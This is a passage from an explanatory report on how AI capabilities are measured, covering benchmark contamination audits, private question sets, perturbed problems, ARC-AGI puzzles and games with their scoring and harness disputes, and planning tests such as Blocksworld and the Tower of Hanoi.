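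OpenAI then looked for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the description, official fix and tests for each task, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much specific detail each answer contained, and in the worst cases a second check made sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a problem and its fix, including the exact line numbers, when given only the task's identification code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

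This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. A programmer who uses the same software might well have learned some of the same details from its release notes. OpenAI did find that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, and it stopped reporting the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After another audit, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while a separate group of engineers flagged 34.1%.

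If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 points. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, it passed nearly 8 points' worth. Some of those passes were probably incomplete fixes, because some tests checked too little. But the engineers named that as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks, so some passes must have come from lucky guesses, sensible inference or prior knowledge.

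The two audits show that a 57-point rise in eight months can't be read as an equal rise in the ability to solve new problems, though neither shows that the models can't program.

A probe like OpenAI's can show that a model has seen a problem but can never rule this out, because the right question might still bring the memory out. Some benchmark designers therefore keep adding new problems so they can test a model on ones published after its training ended. LiveCodeBench does this with problems from programming contests. Others put a distinctive string of characters, called a canary, in their test files so that developers can filter the files out of training data. This works only if developers do the filtering and nobody copies the problems without the string.

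### Private questions

The other common defence is to keep the questions secret. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis announced the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Private datasets make up most of the index for the first time, according to a notice listed on its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The company had begun the change in September, when it gave more weight to unpublished test sets "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

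According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, tests with private questions or hidden answers now have 60% of the weight in the index. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version and 12 points behind in the new one, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. But Kimi's weights were not yet available, and the best models that people could actually download scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Opus 5.5 soon lost first place to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on October 28.

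IT之家 argues that keeping test questions private removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public ones. That may be partly right, but the evidence is weak because Artificial Analysis changed the tasks and their weights at the same time. The wider gap could mean that open-weight models are worse at the new tasks. One of the widest gaps was on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult exam questions that Artificial Analysis lists as not private, where Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi 37%. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, an open-weight DeepSeek model scored 28% and beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 25.7%.

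A cleaner comparison would give each model two sets of questions of the same kind and difficulty, one public and one private, and measure how much its score drops on the private set. Even private questions aren't perfectly secret, because testers usually have to send them to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them.

### Changing a known problem

If a model has memorised the answer to a problem, changing the numbers should reveal this. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by Apple researchers, turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and quantities. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, although the strongest models' scores hardly changed.

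A second experiment lowered scores more than the first. It added a remark that had no bearing on the answer, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Every model's score fell, by up to 65% for the weakest.

The experiment may measure distraction more than memory. Schoolchildren also tend to assume that every number in a problem is relevant, and the experiment had no comparison group of people solving the same versions.

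*MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating recall from reasoning. It takes 279 of the hardest problems in a benchmark of competition mathematics and adds two new versions of each. The original method still works on the simple version, but a small edit makes it fail on the hard one. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the hard versions and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. The models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked.

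Some of that loss must occur because the hard versions are harder for anyone. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date, so their figures don't describe current assistants. The technique is still useful, including outside mathematics. In the shoe shop, a tester could keep the story almost the same but change the records so that the Saturday losses come from a bus route that no longer runs. If an agent still orders a card reader, it hasn't looked at the evidence.

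### What else the test has to control

A model's score of 40% is hard to interpret until people have attempted the same task for the first time, with the same instructions and tools. The comparison also depends on who those people are. Artificial Analysis notes that on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, experts with doctorates scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% even with web access. A model that scored 50% would be well ahead of the people from other fields but well behind the experts. The ARC-AGI puzzles avoid much of this problem because they need little specialist knowledge.

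A test's harness can also give agents help that is easy to miss. AA-Briefcase, a private test by Artificial Analysis, resembles the shoe-shop problem on a larger scale, with agents working on business projects that run for several weeks and involve thousands of source files. The prompt lists the exact names of the files to submit. Later tasks may also come with a reference version of earlier work, the same for every model. This sensibly keeps one early mistake from ruining all the later work. But an agent that blamed the wrong cause in week one may start week two with a diagnosis it didn't make, which would not happen in a real shop.

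The number of attempts can change a result completely. Artificial Analysis generally uses a measure called pass@1, the share of first attempts that succeed. It often runs each question several times and averages the results:

pass@1 = (1/k) · Σ pᵢ

Here k is the total number of attempts, and pᵢ is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Its pass@1 is 70%, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures. The 99.8% is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt, as a program can for much of mathematics and coding. For the shoe shop, somebody would have to compare five diagnoses and choose one, which is part of solving the problem.

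Cost raises a similar issue, because a system with a large budget can try many more approaches before it answers. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5's score on the new index rises by 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Two models with the same score may therefore have needed very different amounts of trial and error, which readers can't see if the score is published without its cost.

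Finally, the tester has to decide how much credit to give for partial success. Artificial Analysis uses different rules in different tests. In AutomationBench-AA, where agents work across simulated office software, a model gets credit for the share of objectives it completes but scores zero for the whole task if it breaks a safeguard. An agent that finds the faulty card reader and orders a new one, but also emails every customer without permission, could score zero. GDP.pdf, a test on long documents, passes a model on a task only if it meets every criterion. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 each. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 95% if it got credit for each criterion, but it would fully pass only about 51% of the tasks.

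### People rely on familiar material too

When sales fall, an experienced shop manager remembers the last time it happened and first checks what turned out to be wrong then, rather than inventing a theory of retail. If using familiar material meant that an assistant wasn't solving problems independently, the same would be true of nearly everyone.

People also misapply what they know, much as the models in *MATH-Perturb* did. In an experiment that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people measured out amounts of water with jars of different sizes. After solving several problems with the same three-jar method, many kept using it when a much shorter one would work. When the old method did not work, some failed to solve a problem that needed only one subtraction.

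A test can measure how quickly performance falls as a problem becomes less familiar, but it can't sensibly look for thinking that doesn't draw on experience. The tester might first change only the names and numbers in the shoe-shop task, then the cause of the fall in new customers, then the rules of the business itself, so that the shop rents shoes by the week and a summer fall in new customers is normal. People and models would both do worse at each step. If a model began ahead of people and ended far behind them, its early lead would have depended mostly on familiar material. If both declined at the same rate, it would be hard to argue that the model was merely repeating its training while the people were thinking.

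The tester can also measure how much help someone needs to recover from a failure. After failing the shoe-rental version, one person may need a single worked example to succeed, while another may need five. Counting how many examples a model needs in its context comes close to measuring what Chollet means by intelligence.

It is hard to judge how unfamiliar a problem is to a model. A shop that rents out shoes seems strange to most people, but a model may have been trained on hundreds of pages about bowling alleys and ski resorts, which rent out footwear too. Even a developer with access to the training data can search more easily for copies of a problem than for everything that resembles it.

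## Puzzles and games that no one has explained to the system

If nobody can list everything in a model's training data that resembles a given problem, a tester can invent problems that resemble that data as little as possible. François Chollet has been doing this since 2019 with the ARC-AGI tests, which apply his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that he and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, now runs the tests. Its donors include AI companies, although it says sponsors get no privileged access to the hidden problems.

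The first two tests are puzzles on coloured grids, and the third is a set of small video games without instructions. Language models initially scored close to zero on the first and third tests, then improved quickly. People who study the tests disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning and how much comes from practice or better software around the model.

### Guessing the rule behind a grid

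In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, typically three. Each pair has an input grid and an output grid, and the same unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the output. For example, each input grid might have several blue outlines on a black background, and the output grid might be the same except that the outlines without gaps are filled with yellow. The solver has to notice that gaps matter, then fill the right outlines in a test grid where all the shapes are new.

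The grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, in ten colours. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every task follows a different logic and needs only knowledge that children typically have before age four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. People take about 30 seconds over a typical ARC-AGI-1 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced the third test.

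Models that answered immediately scored very poorly. According to Chollet's summary, quoted in Willison (2024), scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although models improved greatly at most other tasks in those four years. In 2020, a program that used no language won a public contest with a score of about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

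Scores on ARC-AGI jumped in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3, a model that wrote out long reasoning before it answered. It scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The second score passed the 85% threshold for ARC Prize's grand prize, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that the prize also requires an efficient, open-source solution.

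ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the format but combines several rules in one task, and each task takes people about five minutes. GPT-5 scored below 20%. Later that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% at $0.81 a task, or 54% at $31 a task when run in software that made it check and revise its answers. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* records 52.9% for GPT-5.2 at $1.90 a task. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that by the time the third test came out, Chollet thought leading models passed the existing benchmarks easily.

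A model could match a typical person on ARC-AGI-2 while scoring well below 100%. ARC Prize kept a task if at least two people solved it, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* discusses cases where only two to five of nine people found the intended solution.

### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize doesn't attribute the whole rise to better reasoning. Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorising the answers, but the private puzzles were much like the public ones. A developer could have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates that this could produce millions of puzzles. A model trained on that many would probably have practised something very close to any new puzzle, so it would need little new reasoning to solve it.

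The evidence that something like this happened comes from Gemini 3. Models receive the grids as numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or which colour each number stood for. Yet the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that thinks for longer, included "Target is Green (3)" and a pattern in "Magenta (6)", which are the right colours for those numbers in ARC's code.

This is good evidence that Google's training data included ARC material, but weak evidence that Google deliberately trained its model on large numbers of such puzzles. The public puzzles had been online for six years, and contest winners have to publish their code, so a model could have picked up the colour code from ordinary web pages. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the familiarity helped or tell whether it was intentional. OpenAI openly trained o3 on the public ARC training set,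 which is meant to show solvers the format.

Very small models give another reason for caution about the scores. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, had no pretraining on text and can't write a sentence. It revises a draft answer up to 16 times and gets 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Solving these puzzles is much weaker evidence of general ability in a program built for them than in a person, who can also book a holiday or settle an argument.

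A second small model, CompressARC, solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks without any practice on similar puzzles. It has only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random numbers and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card before producing an answer. It searches for the most compact description of the examples, on the principle that a short rule that fits is more likely to be right. So a model without broad ability can score on ARC-AGI-1 through either dense training or a well-chosen design.

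### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and the rest covers only how to reply, so the player has to discover what counts as winning. This falls between the version of the shoe-shop task that gives only a goal and the version that gives none.

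*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the public games, LS20, in which the player carries a symbol that must match a target before it reaches the goal. Touching some markers rotates the symbol, and touching others changes its colour. The player also has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once.

A newcomer knows none of this. ARC Prize divides the newcomer's task into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In LS20, exploration means touching odd-looking cells to see what they do. Modelling means inferring a rule from the results, for example that a particular marker always rotates the symbol by the same amount. Goal-setting means guessing that the symbol has to match the target, and planning means finding a route that makes the necessary changes before the energy runs out. The player must also revise the plan when a station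 turns out to be empty.

The designers tried hard to keep prior knowledge out of the games, which contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things and never use green to mean "go". They treated two games as probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Random key presses win the first level of the game LS20 about once in 355 tries, while ARC Prize's limit for levels in general was one random success in 10,000.

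Of the 135 games, 25 are public and easier than the rest. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to score commercial models, which carries the usual small risk of a leak. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition with open-source entries. The private games use rules that can't be learned from the public ones, because ARC Prize thought that too much similarity between the two had weakened its earlier tests.

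### How people did

ARC Prize tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They got the same prompt as the models, did not know that the games came from an AI test, and had one attempt at each game. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

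ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. It doesn't mean that a typical person finishes them all. In the public set, which contains the easier games, all 10 players finished R11L, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35. The published figures for all 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

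ARC Prize also discarded or revised any candidate game that people found too hard, which partly explains the 100%. A test of problems that are easy for people has to exclude the hard ones, and the paper describes how ARC Prize did so. A critic who writes as momom2 therefore goes too far in calling this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers picked their measure to get the contrast they wanted. But comparing "humans 100%" with a model's percentage is misleading, because the human figure comes from the best few people on each game and the model's comes from one model on all of them. OpenAI analyzed the gameplay logs and estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public set under the rules for models.

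### How the scoring works

The score depends on action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. Thinking doesn't count as an action. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took, and uses the upper median as the baseline. If four people completed the level, the baseline is the third-best result.

With h for the baseline and a for the agent's number of actions, the score for level l is

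S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²)

and an uncompleted level scores 0. Each level has a weight equal to its number, so later levels count for more:

game score = Σ l · S_l / Σ l

The game score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final score is the average over all games.

A hypothetical game has five levels, one fewer than the minimum for a real game. An agent completes the first four, mostly slowly, and fails the fifth.

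| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total (15) | | | | 2.5 |

The agent completes 80% of the levels and scores 2.5/15, or 16.7%. If it had matched the baseline on the first four levels and still failed the last, it would have scored 66.7%, so slow play lowers its score by 50 percentage points. Part of that loss comes from squaring, without which the same agent would score 30%.

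*ARC-AGI-3* gives two different maximum scores for a level on which an agent beats the baseline. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of about 1.32, but its text puts the maximum at 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, also sets the maximum at 1.15. An agent reaches that score with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and any further saving earns nothing. The extra 0.15 can make up for a weaker score on another level in the same game, but not for a level the agent didn't complete.

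At the March launch, the baseline was the second-best person's performance and the cap was 1.0. ARC Prize changed both after seeing that one unlucky early choice could spoil an otherwise excellent game. The change added only about half a percentage point to scores, so it can't explain the rise that followed.

momom2 also objects that the measure comes close to asking whether an agent matches people or not. It isn't quite so blunt, because an agent that needs 25% more actions than the baseline on every level still scores 64%. At the low end, the complaint is fair. An agent that finishes every level with five times as many actions as people gets 4%, which looks like near-total failure.

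### From half a percent to 62.7%

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. A model that completed only the first level of every game at the baseline's pace would score higher than all four, with 4.8% if the games had six levels each or 1.8% if they had ten. The squared formula is therefore not the main reason the scores are so low.

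By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Zeng and colleagues put the highest official score at about 30% for models whose training data ended before the games came out.

GPT-6 Astra's results appeared on September 3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since then, so these results don't show which assistant is now best at the games.

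Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure presumably comes from the adapter runs, since a model that efficient on nearly every level would have scored well above 62.7%. ARC Prize also found that more reasoning made Astra cheaper to run. With the Standard harness, the full test cost $48,090 at medium effort, for a score of 38.6%, but $26,098 at maximum effort, because longer reasoning before each move led to far fewer moves.

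### How much the model may remember between moves

ARC Prize originally decided that official scores would involve no harness. Some software has to pass the grids to the model, so in practice every model got the same minimal software and no tools. In ARC Prize's view, a future AGI would not need task-specific outside help, and a score should reflect the model's general intelligence, not that of the engineers who prepared it for the games.

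An ARC Prize experiment supports this. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

The TR87 result shows that the model could read the grids well enough to play. ARC Prize also concluded that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but the evidence for this is thinner. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the paper's three listed target games. If the researchers hadn't seen either game, their harness transferred to one new game and failed on another, so transfer was inconsistent rather than absent. BP35 is hard for people too, but nine of the 14 who tried it completed at least seven of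 its nine levels, while the model made no progress.

OpenAI raised a different objection in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. That is room for at most 42 grids of 4,096 cells each, and some levels take longer than that.

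OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard setup, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

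The two sides were partly talking about different things. ARC Prize's experiment concerned software with built-in strategies for the games, whereas OpenAI's settings contain nothing about the games and are on by default in ChatGPT. People at the testing centre also remembered, at move 30, why they had made move 29, and it is hard to see why a test of learning should remove that memory.

By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores for both setups. The same weights played the games both times, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the 37-point gap between the scores as a reason to distrust the 99.9%. The Standard score shows how well a model does when it must write down everything it will need later, and it is the better one for comparing companies. The adapter score is more relevant to how far today's assistants are from general intelligence,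 because that setup is closer to the system people use. Still, Astra came close to a perfect score only when the software preserved its train of thought, though it solved much of the set with only its own notes.

### Agents that write the rules as a program

Another kind of harness changes what the model does with its discoveries. In Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, the model writes its theory of the game as a computer program. The program, P, takes the current screen o, the next action a and its own record z of earlier events, and predicts the next screen:

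(predicted screen, new record) = P(z, o, a)

The harness first replays every move made so far and reports each one whose result the program gets wrong. The model corrects the program, and the harness checks it against the whole history again. The model can then search for a winning sequence of moves inside the program, without using any actions in the real game. When the model plays the sequence, the harness compares each new screen with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch.

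On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which already lets it keep notes and run programs. In Schema, it scored 99.2%, and used 57% of the actions in the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema to see which ones mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
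| Without checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without searching for moves inside the program | 59.2% |
| With the theory in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The last version did worst, and a game of LS20 shows why. The agent assumed it could reuse the refuelling stations. After the first sign that something was wrong, it followed its plan for another 42 actions, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

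ARC Prize would not count these results. The public games are easier, and anyone designing a harness can study them first. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human games, to show that a perfect score can be meaningless. Schema's results on other tests are therefore better evidence that its method is general. In DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 11 of the 21 public games with basic software and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with basic software and all 21 with Schema.

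Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge. The claim about understanding seems right, since the weights were the same in each comparison. But Schema also supplies a method, which is to state a theory precisely, test it against all the evidence and stop when it fails. This would correspond to the version of the shoe-shop example in which the tester names the method. People also have to learn this very general method, but an agent that needs someone else to impose it is less independent than one that adopts it unprompted.

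Astra seems to have made some progress towards that. ARC Prize observed that Astra represented the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening and plan moves. In the spring, ARC Prize had predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, citing step-by-step reasoning, which began as outside software and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

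### What a perfect score would establish

*ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the test as matching human action efficiency, on average, in private games that the system has not seen before. With the adapter, Astra has nearly done this on the semi-private games. When ARC Prize launched the test, it described the gap between people and models as the gap "between AI that can follow instructions" and AI that can explore and adapt (ARC Prize, 2026). Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The best score on the common setup then rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months.

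ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and 55 games can't cover every skill. The games' designers have also made sure that a solution exists, that the opening level teaches the controls and that the rules stay fixed while the player thinks, whereas someone trying to reverse a shop's falling sales has none of these assurances.

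The test also measures efficiency more narrowly than Chollet's definition, which counts everything a system has previously learned from. The score counts only moves, leaving out computation and the pretraining that gave Astra far more experience than any of the people had. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $15 for each game they tried, plus the $5 bonus if they finished.

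ARC Prize warned that a developer could train a model on large numbers of invented games in the ARC-AGI-3 style, as it suspected with the grids, and no one can tell from a score alone whether this has happened. The 55 fully private games would be a better check, but running Astra on them would mean sending them to OpenAI's servers, after which they would be no more private than the others.

ARC Prize expected to need further tests. The paper describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that "necessitates new versions", and the Astra announcement repeats that the benchmarks must advance as the models do. Chollet's criterion for AGI, from December 2024, doesn't depend on any one benchmark. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That is difficult to confirm, because designers who can no longer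 create such tasks with grids and games may still be able to create them in other formats.

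## Planning and carrying out tasks of many steps

The ARC-AGI-3 games mix planning with exploration, because a player has to discover the rules before it can plan. Researchers can also test planning by itself, by supplying the rules, the starting position and the goal, and asking only for a list of actions that leads from one to the other. The best models now match specialised planning software on such tests. They are much less dependable at carrying out long tasks on a computer, where information is scattered and things change along the way.

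### What planning involves

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table. C sits on A, and B stands alone. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

Each arrangement of the blocks is a state. An action turns one state into another and is possible only under certain conditions. For example, block A can't move while block C is on it. The goal is a condition that the final state must meet, and a plan is a list of actions that leads to such a state.

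The arm can reach the goal in three moves by putting C on the table, B on C and then A on B. The obvious approach, taking the two halves of the goal in order, needs more moves because after putting C on the table and A on B, the arm has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. A program can find the shorter plan by looking further ahead, which planning researchers call search. Three blocks allow only 13 arrangements, so a program could examine them all. Five blocks allow 501 and ten allow nearly 59 million, so on larger problems a planning program has to estimate which moves look promising and try those first.

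Checking a plan means confirming that each action will be possible when it is due and that the final state meets the goal. Replanning begins when the actual state differs from the one the plan predicted. If B slips off C and lands on the table, the arm has to repeat the second move, because the third would otherwise put A on a block that is in the wrong place.

In most formal tests of planning, a model writes the whole plan at once, and a program then checks it in an imaginary world where nothing goes wrong. When a plan is carried out, actions can fail, as when a block slips. An agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next, so it can repair mistakes if it notices them. A system could be good at writing plans but poor at carrying them out, or the reverse.

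### From five blocks to hundreds

*PlanBench* (2022) turned problems of this kind into a standard test for language models. In a companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the problems had at most five blocks, and most needed no more than eight moves. GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model, still did poorly, while people in a preliminary comparison solved 78%. GPT-4 also fell short on most of the PlanBench tasks.

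A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the structure of the problems but changes the words, so that "pick up" might become "attack". This doesn't affect planning software, which uses only the structure. Language models before late 2024 solved only a few percent of the disguised problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% when random strings replaced the words. The drop of about 60 points when only the words changed shows that the model relied heavily on familiar words.

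Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they later updated with newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools and received a formal description of each task, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. A program then checked every plan. The competition's winning planners had half an hour for each of the same tasks.

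| System | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow lead depends on which domains the competition included. It did especially well in Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts), which both involve repeating similar actions. In the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Scorpion Maidu also runs on a single processor core and typically takes seconds, whereas the models need large clusters of specialised chips. Any valid plan counted, however long, and planning software is still well ahead on the harder problem of finding the shortest plan.

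Gemini's visible reasoning on the disguised tasks shows that in four of the domains it regularly worked out which well-known problem lay behind the random strings, for example by recognising a warehouse puzzle from its grid and its pushing rule, while in the other four it never did. The disguise lowered its total by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the ones it didn't. If the model had mainly been recalling familiar problems, its total should have fallen more in the domains it didn't recognise. The result is fairly good evidence that it can plan from the rules alone, at least when it gets all of them in a precise form.

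Much of what Gemini does when planning may still not be search. Corrêa and colleagues found that in block problems it often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement from the bottom up. This method always works and requires almost no looking ahead. People use such methods too, so it would be unreasonable to mark a model down for knowing one, but a method for stacking blocks doesn't help with a different problem, such as changing travel plans after a flight is cancelled.

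### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, seemed to show that reasoning models failed on long problems. The researchers used puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023.

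The models' success rate collapsed at seven or eight disks. With more disks than that, they also produced less reasoning, even though the problems were harder.

Critics replied that the models had run out of room to write down so many moves. That does not explain the failures at the sizes where the collapse began. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves with eight disks, and within about 100 of the 1,023 with ten, long before the models reached any limit. To address the objection for larger puzzles, they removed those with more than 12 disks.

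A second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the original experiments included starting positions with no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which retested two of the puzzles, notes this problem. Failing to solve an impossible puzzle doesn't show a weakness in the model, so those results should not count.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. It reports very high accuracy in what it calls preliminary testing. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning than the comment suggests, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and a model could have written the program from memory. The comment's stronger point is that a simple rule gives each next move, so the puzzle is long without being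 hard to plan, and a mistake at move 40 is a failure to carry out a procedure.

The remaining finding is that reasoning models of early 2025 could know a procedure and still fail to follow it for a few hundred steps, even with plenty of room left for output. That finding is now dated, because later in 2025 GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for controlling a lift in the test by Corrêa and colleagues. But one plan in one domain doesn't show that it can do so regularly. An assistant with tools would write a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle and run it, as a sensible person would.

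### How small errors add up

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. At 99% a step, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% a step, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. The agent can therefore complete tasks ten times as long at about the same rate, after an improvement that would hardly show on a test of single steps.

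Recovering from mistakes has the same effect. Suppose the agent still makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do damage. Only one step in a thousand now ruins the task, and the chance of completing 100 steps again rises from 37% to 90%. People constantly rely on recovery when they type. Hardly anyone types a hundred words without an error, but most people can correct their errors as they go.

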